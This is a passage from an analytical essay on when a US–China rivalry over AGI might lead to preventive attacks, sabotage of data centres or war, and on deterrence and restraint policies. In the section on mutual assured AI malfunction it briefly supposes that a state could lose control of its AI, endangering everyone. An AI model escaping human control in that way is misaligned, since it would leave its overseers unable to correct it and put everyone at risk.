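Suppose B would lose a quarter as much by attacking A as it would from A's breakthrough. B should then attack if its confidence that A is about to succeed, multiplied by the chance that an attack would stop A, is above 25 per cent. As A gets closer, B grows more confident, but the chance of stopping A falls because A has less work left to do and has had time to copy its system to other sites. The table uses invented figures to show how these two changes interact.

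| Months before A succeeds | B's confidence | Chance an attack would work | Product | Product if B is sceptical until three months before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5% | 80% | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 20% | 70% | 14% | 4% |
| 6 | 45% | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 12% | 14% |

In the ordinary case, B attacks about six months before A succeeds, when B still thinks A is less than 50% likely to succeed. By the final month, B is much more confident that A will succeed, but it is too late to attack.

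The last column represents an argument that Rendall and colleagues made in October 2026. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but they are also less likely to start a preventive war. This protection would weaken if a rival's AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation quickly builds a better one.

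In the table, a sceptical B puts the chance that A will succeed at 5 per cent until three months before, then sees A's systems improving themselves and becomes 90 per cent sure. Scepticism prevents an attack at six months but makes the temptation stronger at three. If B became convinced only in the last month, it would never attack, because an attack would then be too unlikely to succeed. So disbelief might postpone the danger and make it more sudden, or last long enough to prevent an attack.

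Public statements are a poor guide to how sceptical governments are. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. They also find that China, at least in public, isn't obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, but warn that it may feel forced to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

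Import AI points out that officials need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but that advisers who explain what it might do may also make officials more tempted to attack a rival that is developing it.

Exercises with American participants suggest that such beliefs would quickly affect policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought that having AGI first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Two officials with the same intelligence report could therefore disagree about whether the last months had begun.

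Even a well-timed attack could make B's position worse. IAPS expects the US government to take a more active role in AI if China starts sabotaging American projects. An attack that delayed one company by a few months might lead the government to combine several companies' chips and researchers in a better-protected national project.

### While the leader still has a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash give more weight to the period after a breakthrough, when one state has AGI and expects a rival to get it too. They assume rapid progress towards AGI may continue and ask how this would affect relations between states. In their framework, a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that would leave it exposed to a hostile rival and believes that using force to avoid this would be worth the losses.

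Burdette and Demelash judge the pressure to attack by four variables, quoted in Import AI: the shift in power a state expects, how well preventive strategies would work, how much they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They applied this framework to three scenarios and found an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely than an attack to prevent one, though war was improbable in both cases. This ranking is only relative, and would hold whether the chances were 2 and 1 per cent or 0.2 and 0.1 per cent.

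The follower seems to have more to lose from a shift in power. It might fear losing its independence if its rival gets AGI, while a leader that loses its monopoly only returns to rough equality. But the leader can be much surer that its loss is coming, because it has seen AGI work and may have good evidence that the follower is only months behind.

The leader may also have better means of attack. It could use AGI to find weaknesses in its rival's data centres, while a follower trying to prevent a monopoly would have to rely on older tools. If the leader's AI also protected it from retaliatory cyberattacks, attacking would be less risky, though that protection would do little against nuclear retaliation. The leader's task is harder in one respect, because it has to stop every rival close to AGI, and perhaps stop them again when they rebuild.

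Beliefs about whether conflict is inevitable probably make the follower more likely to attack. A state that expects its rival to dominate it may see a fight as unavoidable, whereas a state with a monopoly on AGI might get what it wants through threats. If so, Burdette and Demelash's ranking depends mostly on the leader being surer of what is coming and better able to prevent it. The ranking could easily be reversed if AGI proved little help in attacking a rival's AI programme.

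A short monopoly on AGI may not give the leader enough time to use its advantage. Suppose country A gets AGI in January, country B will get it in August, and A's armed forces need six months to make use of it. A then has only July to attack with AGI's help before B has it too. If B were five months behind, A could attack before B got AGI only with the forces it already had. A cyberattack might need much less preparation, so a short monopoly is more likely to lead to sabotage than to a conventional war.

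*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits from being first.

A leader with a permanent advantage would have no deadline for attacking, while the follower would have every reason to attack before the breakthrough. The beliefs that make war most likely could therefore also make the period before AGI the most dangerous, unless the leader thinks it can make its monopoly permanent only by attacking and setting the follower back a year or two.

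A leader that wanted to keep its monopoly would probably first demand that its rivals stop their most advanced training runs and let inspectors check that they had, then decide what to do if they refused. Such a demand might be the sign that this period had begun.

A leader also has less dangerous ways to stay ahead. It can tighten export controls, protect its models from theft and use AGI to improve its own systems faster. These measures might preserve its advantage for years, or the leader might at least believe they could. The United States let its nuclear monopoly end without a war.

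### If there is no clear peak

All these accounts assume that at some point attacking a great power would look worthwhile. If Fearon is right that even a state with AGI couldn't reliably disarm a nuclear rival, that point may never come. The peak in danger could also disappear if power shifts slowly enough for B to compensate A as it happens.

Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who argue that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much. If so, AGI might arrive in a single month but affect the military balance gradually over ten years. Perry World House adds that if policymakers recognise how little battlefield advantage comes from having AGI first, they will have less reason to race or keep their work secret.

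On this view, a war that damaged AI programmes would probably start over something other than AI. In March 2026, for example, Iranian bombs hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during Iran's war with the United States. Most attacks on nuclear facilities also came during wars that had begun for other reasons. A forecaster who accepted this view would watch Taiwanese politics more closely than the release dates of new models.

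The political scientist Karl Mueller gives the best reason to doubt that deterrence would remove the peak in danger. In his chapter for Perry World House, he argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. A government that fears a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is impossible. He also notes that an attacker could use cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination and hope to stay unidentified. The threat of retaliation is weak against an attacker the victim can't identify, so nuclear weapons might prevent a war over AI without preventing a peak in sabotage.

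### Which answers fit together

| Most dangerous period | Who is tempted to attack | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Years of uncertainty before AGI | Either side | Less published, and rivals' estimates diverge |
| A very fast race | Mainly the follower, or nobody in a flash war | Less testing, and more military decisions left to AI |
| Last months before a breakthrough | Follower | Secret national project, or AI visibly improving itself |
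| Monopoly after a breakthrough | Leader | Demands that rivals stop their programmes |
| No clear peak | Neither side because of AI alone | A political crisis over something else |

Kreps's view and that of Burdette and Demelash could both be right, because the greatest danger can mean the highest total risk or the highest risk in a given month. Suppose again that the approach to AGI lasts 20 years with a 0.5 per cent chance of war each year, and that it is followed by a seven-month monopoly with a 3 per cent chance of war over the whole period. Each month of the monopoly is about ten times as dangerous as a month of the approach, but the approach carries about three times the total risk because it lasts much longer.

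These views are harder to reconcile on what happens once AGI exists. Kreps expects it to help rivals understand each other, while Burdette and Demelash expect it to give its owner a reason to attack. Kreps's view is more plausible than theirs if both countries get AGI at about the same time, but less plausible if one gets it well before the other. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI could let countries make binding commitments. That would remove the main cause of preventive war, but the lagging country would first have to trust a commitment that the leading country's AI had helped design.

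The same race could have one dangerous period just before a breakthrough and another just after it, which is why *Riesgos geopolíticos* treats the whole transition as dangerous. But a forecaster can't add the two risks together, because if a rival stops the leader from getting AGI, the leader never has a monopoly to defend. If the rival's attack only delayed the leader, it might make the later period more dangerous, since the leader would then have AGI and a recent reason to think that war with the rival was inevitable.

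Disbelief in AGI would reduce the follower's temptation more than the leader's. B's government may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it sees proof, but A's government will have seen its own system work. The months before a breakthrough could therefore pass peacefully, and the state that already had AGI would be the first to take its military value seriously. This supports Burdette and Demelash's ranking even if B would have had more to fear.

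If power shifts gradually, the danger would not peak sharply just before or after a breakthrough, because no single month would matter much. The misjudgements Kreps describes and a flash war would both still be possible, since neither requires one side to be pulling ahead. Nuclear deterrence could make every kind of attack less likely without changing which kind is most likely. That would fit Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is improbable even in the period they consider relatively dangerous.

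## What rivals can observe, and how a forecast changes their behaviour

A secret national project or a self-improving AI system can alarm a rival only if the rival knows about it. Governments can see some parts of each other's AI programmes quite well. A large data centre takes many months to build, and satellites can photograph its halls, cooling equipment and power lines. An analyst can estimate from the power supply how many chips the site could run. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 70,000.

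Finding out who uses the chips is much harder. Customs records and company accounts help, but they can miss smuggled and rented chips, which is partly why published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from fivefold to 16-fold. Power use may not reveal what a site is doing either, since one training a new model can draw as much as one answering customers' questions.

The size of the largest site is probably a poorer guide than it used to be. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, works best on many chips close together. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026. Much of the compute now goes to later stages of training, and companies can spread parts of those stages over several sites.

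Satellites can't detect better algorithms. Suppose B's researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the chips. If doubling compute puts a developer 3.25 months further ahead, as IFP's figures imply, B has gained 3.25 months with no change at any of its sites. Outsiders also can't test the models a company keeps to itself, which already makes published lags uncertain by months. The use of AI in AI research may be the hardest to observe. A company whose AI systems did most of its research might stop hiring and publish nothing, so outsiders could mistake it for a company in trouble.

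Rivals know most about the models that companies have released, since anyone can test those, so they have better information about what the other side could do some months ago than about what it can do now. Governments sometimes know little about their own companies' work too. RAND researchers recommended that the US government get a better view of frontier AI development after running the Societal Warfare games, in which players faced a Chinese campaign to exploit American anger about AI. If the US government has trouble checking what an American company has built, the Chinese government presumably finds it even harder.

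### What better intelligence does to the risk

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) presents a model of two enemies in which a state attacks less often when it can see its rival's progress more clearly.

In one model, a country secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb. If it doesn't build one, it can open its facilities to prove that. If it keeps them closed, its enemy gets an intelligence report, which is correct with a known probability, and decides whether to attack. An attack always destroys the bomb if there is one.

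The paper's numerical example gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The country under suspicion wants the bomb very badly.

| Outcome | Value to the suspected country | Value to its enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| No bomb, no attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| No bomb, attack | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bomb, attack | 0 | 0.7 |

There is a 90 per cent chance that the country finds inspections so humiliating or dangerous that it would rather suffer an attack than open its facilities.

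Suppose intelligence reports are right 80 per cent of the time, and the enemy attacks only after a report of a bomb. If a bomb is worth 1 to the country when it escapes attack and 0 when it doesn't, building one is worth 0.2. If having no bomb is worth 0.15 when the country is left alone and 0.1 when it is attacked, not building is worth 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14. The country would therefore build, and the enemy, knowing this, could no longer trust a report of no bomb. To remove the incentive to build, the enemy has to attack some of the time even after such a report. In equilibrium it does so 37.5 per cent of the time, which makes building and not building equally attractive. A country with no bomb therefore has a 37.5 per cent chance of being attacked even when the intelligence report is correct.

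Applying the paper's formulas to other levels of accuracy shows how much better intelligence can help.

| Accuracy of reports | Chance the country builds | Attack after a report of a bomb | Attack after a report of no bomb | Overall chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| 80% | 74% | 100% | 37.5% | 73% |
| 95% | 6% | 90% | 0% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 86% | 0% | 2% |

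When intelligence is very accurate, the country rarely builds a bomb because it expects its enemy to find out. The enemy knows this, so it suspects that a report of a bomb may be wrong and sometimes does not attack. Attacks become rare, but at 95 per cent accuracy almost half of them still hit a country that has no bomb.

Most of the improvement comes when accuracy crosses a threshold of about 86 per cent, where the chance of attack falls from 77 to 26 per cent. (The paper prints the threshold as 82, but its own formula gives 86.) Raising accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent barely reduces the chance of attack, and it makes the country more likely to build a bomb because the enemy attacks less often after a report of no bomb.

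Both sides gain from better intelligence, so Jelnov and colleagues suggest that the suspected country might benefit from leaking information to its enemy. Better intelligence can also replace inspections. In the example, a country that loses little by opening its facilities does so when intelligence reports are 80 per cent accurate, but not when they are 95 per cent accurate.

The result depends on the suspected country giving up the bomb if it expects its enemy to notice. AI companies would probably keep improving their models even if foreign governments could see everything they did. Clearer information would then do less to deter progress, and a rival might simply use it to time an attack. An accuracy of 86 per cent is also probably out of reach for AGI, since governments don't agree on what they would be looking for.

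The attacker in the model doesn't have to fear retaliation. If nuclear retaliation made attacking worse than leaving the bomb in place, the attacker would never strike, whatever the quality of its intelligence. If the suspected country were less ambitious, and valued being left in peace without a bomb at 0.95 instead of 0.15, the attacker would never strike after a report of no bomb. A country that earned a great deal from ordinary AI and foreign trade might be closer to the higher value.

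Refusing inspections is weak evidence of guilt. Saddam Hussein didn't cooperate fully with inspectors before the 2003 war, though he no longer had the weapons they were looking for. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that he didn't want Iran, Israel or his own supporters to know the weapons were gone, and that he didn't expect the United States to overthrow him. An AI company might refuse simply because inspectors could steal its algorithms.

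Game theorists also disagree about whether uncertainty is dangerous. In an earlier model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, uncertainty can make a weak state less likely to build weapons, because the possibility that it already has them deters an attack. The strong state in that model attacks only if it thinks the weak one is unarmed, whereas in the newer model it wants to destroy the weapon. Which model fits AI better depends on whether AGI would protect its owner or mainly make it a target. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser add in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* that a country without a bomb may want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad.

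### Why most alarms would be false

Even a useful warning sign would usually be a false alarm, because attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of attack is 2 per cent a year, and a sign, such as a rival moving its best researchers into a secret programme, is five times as likely in a year before an attack as in any other year. In 1,000 years there would be 20 attacks. If the sign appeared before only half of them, it would give 10 correct warnings, along with 98 false alarms in the other 980 years. The chance of an attack after the sign appeared would therefore be 10 in 108, or about 9 per cent.

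The yearly chance of 2 per cent may be too high for AI, since Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. If the yearly chance were 0.2 per cent, the same sign would raise it to only 1 per cent. Even starting from 2 per cent, a sign would have to be 49 times as likely when an attack is coming as when it isn't to raise the chance of attack to 50 per cent.

Combining signs helps if they are independent, and two such signs would raise the chance from 2 to 34 per cent. But a government that makes its AI work secret will also stop its researchers from publishing, so an analyst who treats secrecy and a fall in publications as separate signs counts the same decision twice.

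The factor of five is also a guess. With a factor of two, the chance after an alarm would be 4 per cent, and with a factor of 20 it would be 29 per cent. No state has attacked another to stop it from getting AGI, so there is no record for estimating the factor.

A 9 per cent chance of attack can still justify a precaution. If the damage from an attack would be 100 times greater than the expense and risk of preventing it, the precaution is worth taking even though it will be unnecessary nine times out of ten. Keeping a copy of a model at a second site might involve that little expense and risk. Putting missile forces on alert is much riskier, because the rival may think they are about to fire.

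Repeated false alarms can also make officials ignore a real one. Israel raised its alert in the spring of 1973, at considerable expense, and no attack came. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, writes that by October Israeli intelligence had ample evidence that Egypt and Syria were going to attack, but dismissed it because of a preconception that they wouldn't. It also cites Pearl Harbor and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as cases of misread signals.

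It describes Japan's surprise at the atomic bomb differently. Japanese leaders knew about the technology but thought it infeasible, so they didn't expect the United States to build and use a bomb. A government that thinks superintelligence is infeasible could likewise count a rival's data centres correctly for years without worrying about what the rival was trying to build.

### How a forecast can change what it predicts

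Governments read forecasts about themselves, so publishing one can change what happens. Suppose American officials announce that by September they will have fixed the flaws China could use to attack their networks. If China was considering an attack, it now has a reason to act by August. If it expects the Americans to be on alert in August, it might prefer July. The date can keep getting earlier until it reaches the soonest China could be ready. In 1941, Japan had a similar reason to hurry, because MacArthur was expecting reinforcements by the following April.

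A forecast can also prompt defences that reduce the danger. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an attack in 2028 at 30 per cent, and the government responds by spending enough on defence to cut it to 5 per cent. If there is no attack that year, critics can call the forecast alarmist and the forecaster can claim that the warning worked. The outcome doesn't settle the argument, because even if the forecast was exactly right, there would have been a 70 per cent chance of no attack without the new defences.

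Some forecasts also help their authors win money or votes. The US Air Force, which predicted the missile gap, would have received many of the new missiles. An interested party can be right, but readers can ask whether it would also have published a finding of no danger.

People already use AI leads to argue for spending and reform. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that discoveries made with commercial AI will spread rapidly to America's rivals, and calls "the short window before diffusion" Washington's opportunity to build a durable advantage. It recommends that the US government become much faster at assessing breakthroughs and turning them into security capabilities. This advice makes sense if the window is that short. But a Chinese official who reads the article will also learn that influential Americans want to make a temporary lead last,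 which could make waiting look more dangerous.

### How large a lead would be enough

Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead over China would be enough, so a forecast that China will stay seven months behind doesn't show what Washington will do with that lead. Judging by American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", because the lead people want depends more on how threatened they feel than on the measured gap.

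Qian traces part of this to the shock of DeepSeek's success. People accept that China trails on benchmarks but fear that the benchmarks miss a secret advantage, or that China is so good at everything else that the United States must keep its lead in frontier models. She thinks they mistake resources for useful capabilities and generalize from single examples.

Many of these resources are easy to see from abroad. China's electricity supply is huge, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. The heads of AI at Moonshot and Tencent both returned from America, but at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and leading Chinese laboratories paid roughly an eighth of American salaries. Laboratories in both countries pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, even though China's surveillance system supposedly gives its companies more data. This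 is because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers.

Qian's evidence about attitudes in Washington comes from conversations on one trip. Wanting a larger lead can also be a reasonable response to hidden progress. Suppose the United States needs a true lead of at least six months to slow down safely, and its best estimate is seven months with a standard error of three. The chance that the true lead is too small is then 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the lead was large enough, the government would need an estimate of about 11 months, or less with better intelligence. But someone reasoning this way would still have a specific target, and the people Qian met didn't have one.

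### What the exercises show

Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times to test how Americans might respond to a forecast with a date in it. Participants discussed each crisis with someone playing the national security adviser and recommended a response to the president. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, they learned that a leading American company wanted direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

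The participants had to estimate how much time was left, because their advice depended on it. They also had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the company's claim, both of which were hard to judge. Many wanted the government to invest more and relax energy regulations so that American companies could move faster.

Their advice also depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend speeding up American progress or acting against Chinese progress, while those who stressed safety would consider giving up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Some of the options they considered might have helped the United States but made a crisis with China less stable.

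The exercise doesn't show that a shorter deadline causes more aggressive advice. Everyone read about the same 12-month programme, and people who believed time was short may have been more hawkish to begin with. The researchers could test this by telling half the groups that China's programme would take 12 months and the other half that it would take 36. Six discussions among people advising an American president also can't show how Chinese leaders would respond to that advice.

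Two Moonshots is part of a larger series of exercises. RAND's Viral Uplift exercises, about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, involved 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts over ten runs. The Societal Warfare games had seven two-hour sessions, and the players included former federal officials. Rich Girven, who works on the series, says its goal is to prepare people rather than to make predictions.

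RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a newer game designed to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's AI programmes. It is also meant to explore how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. So far, the early plays have produced only initial observations and hypotheses, which are not enough to estimate how likely an attack is.

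Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in another game about the AI race, players who saw their governments falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Burdette and Demelash consider the follower's temptation to attack weaker than the leader's. The players weren't risking real cities, and some may have attacked out of curiosity, so how often they attacked is a poor estimate of how often governments would. Games can still reveal reasons for attacking that analysts have overlooked.

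### What a scorable forecast would have to specify

"The next two years will be dangerous" is impossible to score, because neither war nor peace would prove it wrong. A forecaster has to give a probability, the dates it covers, and a description of the event precise enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it happened. For example:

*There is a 1 per cent chance that, between 1 January and 31 December 2028, the American or Chinese government carries out an attack that shuts down an AI data centre of at least 100 megawatts belonging to a company from the other country for more than seven days.*

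This covers cyberattacks and bombing but leaves out the theft of a model. It includes attacks on data centres abroad, since Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. It also includes an attack during a war over Taiwan, whatever the motive. A forecaster who wanted to count only preventive attacks would need a way to establish motive, and what governments say about their motives is unreliable.

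A forecast also needs someone to judge whether the event happened. Players in the Societal Warfare games struggled to work out who was behind a campaign in time to respond, and in a real case identifying the attacker could take years. Stuxnet was damaging Iranian centrifuges by 2010, but detailed press reports of the American and Israeli role did not appear until 2012. So the forecaster should name the judges in advance, say what evidence they will accept, and give them perhaps three years to decide.

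If a forecast depends on an AI lead, the forecaster has to specify how to measure the lead. They might give a 1 per cent chance of attack if China's average lag on Epoch's index stays below ten months, and 3 per cent if it doesn't. They should also state which policies they assume, such as no new agreement on inspections, so that they can't use a change of policy as an excuse afterwards.

Even a precise forecast of a rare event takes a long time to test. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2 per cent chance of attack every year and another gives 9 per cent. Ten years without an attack would favour the lower figure by only about two to one, and 40 years would favour it by 19 to one. Forecasters could build a track record sooner by also predicting more frequent events, such as changes in the measured lag or new export controls, although skill at predicting those might not carry over to wars.

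A forecaster could keep a forecast from changing what it predicts by sealing it until the period it covers has ended. Sealing makes the forecast a fairer test of the forecaster's skill, but nobody can use it as a warning.

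## Ways to reduce the incentive to attack

In the worked example of preventive war, the leader, A, attacks because fighting now is worth 6 to it and waiting only 3.7. A policy can make waiting the better choice by changing any of five things. The table shows the effect of changing each one while the rest of the example stays the same.

| What the policy changes | In the example | A waits if |
|---|---|---|
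| Size of the power shift | A's chance of winning falls from 80% to 50% | It falls no lower than about 76% |
| Speed of the shift | The whole fall comes in one period | It comes at three points a period |
| Cost of attacking | 2 | It is at least 7 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 80% | It is below 57% |
| Promises | B will leave A with 3 after the shift | B can credibly promise A about 5.6 |

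Each of these changes is large, but smaller changes can be enough when combined. Suppose A's losses from attacking rise from 2 to 3, its chance of winning today falls to 70 per cent, and B can credibly promise to leave A with 4. Fighting is then worth 4 to A and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so A waits. No two of these changes would have been enough without the third.

In his chapter for Perry World House, Karl Mueller names three ways to avert an attack: denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. Punishment means threatening to make the attacker suffer afterwards. Reassurance means convincing a rival that it will be safe if it doesn't attack, which requires promises it can believe. Other proposals would make the power shift smaller or more gradual, for instance by slowing AI development.

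### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to prevent the largest power shifts by threatening to sabotage whoever tries to cause one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Suppose state B's spies learn that state A has started a project that could give it lasting superiority, perhaps by letting AI systems improve each other with little human help. B might first use covert cyberattacks to spoil A's training runs. If that failed, it could physically damage the data centres. If A expects this response, the threat should deter it from starting the project.

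*Superintelligence Strategy* describes two reasons B might want to stop A's AI project. A might succeed and then threaten B's survival, or it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. The second reason could apply even if B trusted A's intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy and think the AI superpowers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), whether or not they have planned for it.

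The paper also argues that the arrangement needs care to remain stable. Each side should know in advance which steps the other would take and in what order, so that a cyberattack doesn't look like the opening of a war. Companies should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. Governments also need to see enough of each other's data centres to tell an ordinary project from a bid for dominance. The paper classes preparing a cyberattack on a data centre as a well-defined technical problem, but calls setting thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects "wicked" problems, which have no clear boundaries and often lead to new problems when people try to solve them.

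B's threat to sabotage A's project has to be quite reliable to deter A. Suppose A gains 10 from a successful bid for dominance and loses 5 from a sabotaged one. A will then refrain only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above two-thirds. B has to notice the project in time, be willing to attack it and succeed. If each of these has an independent 70 per cent chance, B stops the project only 34 per cent of the time, and A goes ahead. Each would need a chance of about 87 per cent to deter A.

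In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that nuclear deterrence is a good model for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Mutual assured destruction deters a state from using weapons by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, to stop a rival from building advanced AI. They also question whether a government could tell when a rival was close enough to building it to justify an attack, and whether sabotage would stop a programme that can spread its work across many sites.

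Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence can work with imperfect intelligence and imprecise red lines, and that the alternatives are worse. They claim, in a passage that Patell and Guest quote, that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." The point about red lines is fair, since nuclear powers have often left theirs vague. But a vague line deters a cautious government better than it deters a government that expects to finish its AI project before anyone notices.

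A six-month lead is in one way the easiest case for MAIM, because B only has to delay A's programme by six months while its own continues, not destroy it. But A can sabotage B in return. If each delays the other by six months, A is still six months ahead, and both now have a reason to expect further attacks. B also has to detect the project, decide what to do and carry out the attack within those six months, which probably means preparing the attack long before it knows whether it will need it.

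Those preparations could themselves start a conflict. To be able to sabotage A's training runs at short notice, B would probably have to plant malicious software in A's data centres in peacetime. If A found it, A couldn't easily tell whether B was keeping a threat in reserve or had already begun to attack.

### Surviving an attack

MAIM works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Mueller has since proposed almost the opposite with David Frelinger, also of RAND. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), they recommend that the United States prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely, whatever course it takes. They offer no plan for winning the race or slowing it down. They draw on the developments that stabilised the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines were probably the most important of these, because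 neither side could expect to destroy the other's before they fired.

The strategy has two parts. One is to make the whole system that produces American AI more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. The other is to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. If China got ahead, these countermeasures would reduce the shift in power, so the United States would have less reason to attack China's programme to prevent that shift.

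Countermeasures can remove a short window. In the earlier example of a new military model, A had a window of four months because B needed seven months to counter the threat after noticing it. The window would be just as long if A led by six months instead of eight. But if B had prepared well enough to respond in three months, its defence would be ready on the same day as A's weapon, leaving no window.

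A company can copy a model to a second site in days, but spare chips, transformers and buildings can take many months to obtain, so most of the preparation has to happen before the lead appears. Copying also makes theft easier. If a spy has a 5 per cent chance per year of stealing the model from each site, keeping it at three sites raises the yearly chance of theft to about 14 per cent.

Resilience could also backfire, because a country about to make a bid for dominance would want to protect its data centres too. In the earlier case, B attacks if its confidence that A is about to succeed, multiplied by the chance that an attack would stop A, is above 25 per cent. At first B is 40 per cent confident and an attack has a 60 per cent chance of working, so the product is 24 per cent and B waits. Then A begins to move its data centres underground. B's confidence rises to 50 per cent, which raises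 the product to 30 per cent. Once A finishes, an attack might have only a 30 per cent chance of working, lowering the product to 15 per cent, so B has a reason to attack during construction.

If building the protection takes six months, the dangerous period lasts as long as the lead. A could reduce the risk by building it early, while few people think AGI is close, or by choosing measures that a rival can't see or that any company worried about hackers and power cuts might take. Protecting both sides' data centres at the same time would also help, although it would take some coordination.

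Whether resilience is safer than MAIM depends partly on what AGI can do. If AGI can't give anyone a decisive advantage, attacking data centres is pointless, and protecting them makes an attack less likely. But if AGI can give A a decisive advantage and A's project is well protected, B would have to rely on its own defences and A's promises.

The threat of punishment can deter attacks even when data centres are poorly protected. The United States and China already threaten each other with nuclear retaliation, and that threat holds whether a lead lasts six months or six years. But neither would believe that the other would start a nuclear war over a spoiled training run, so the threatened response to cyber sabotage has to be more proportionate. The victim would also have to identify the attacker, which can take longer than six months. A government that retaliated before it was sure might punish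 the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

### Promising restraint

Unlike Hendrycks and Khoja, Patell and Guest think a government can build trust deliberately. They define restraint as a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI would make this easy. They call such a threat "trampling". The aim is to convince those adversaries, before they attack, that the United States has made this decision.

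Patell and Guest point out that the promise needs to hold only until B catches up. It also doesn't have to be fully convincing. Suppose B has an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting would be worth 3 to it. B expects A to be ahead for one period, after which the two will be equal again. If B waits, it gets the full stake of 1 now, nothing while A is ahead, and then the 3 it could get by fighting on equal terms. Discounted to today, this is worth 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.43, so B waits.

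Suppose there is a chance q that A will use its lead to permanently leave B with nothing. Waiting is then worth 1 + 2.43 × (1 − q) to B, and B attacks if q is above about 18 per cent. If the lead lasts two periods, this threshold falls to about 9 per cent. A shorter lead is therefore easier to make safe, provided A can't do much permanent damage in that time.

An adversary (B) may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States (A) will obtain one, or that A would abuse it at others' expense. If B puts the probabilities of these at 50, 60 and 80 per cent, each assuming the one before, then q, the probability of all three, is 24 per cent and B attacks. If A can lower the last figure to 50 per cent, q falls to 15 per cent and B waits, even though it still thinks A is as likely as not to abuse a decisive advantage.

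Promises become much harder to believe if an adversary is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power, a difficulty that Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A government can "tie its hands" by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking a promise, for example by staking its reputation on it in public. But this makes the promise credible only if the harm would outweigh what the government could gain by overpowering its adversaries. Otherwise, an aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it is strong enough and then break it.

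Concern for its reputation may not be enough to make a country with a lead in AI keep its promises to rivals. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a country that has just become dominant may not need their cooperation. A deposit that the government loses if it breaks its promise has a similar weakness. If AI makes the economy grow enormously, a sum that looks huge today could be trivial by the time the government has to decide whether to forfeit it.

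A second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a country's leaders or their goals may change. An adversary might trust the current president but not the next one, or might expect the current president to become more aggressive once dominance seemed possible. A six-month lead makes a change of president less likely, unless it spans an inauguration, but it does little to reduce the risk that power will make the current president more aggressive.

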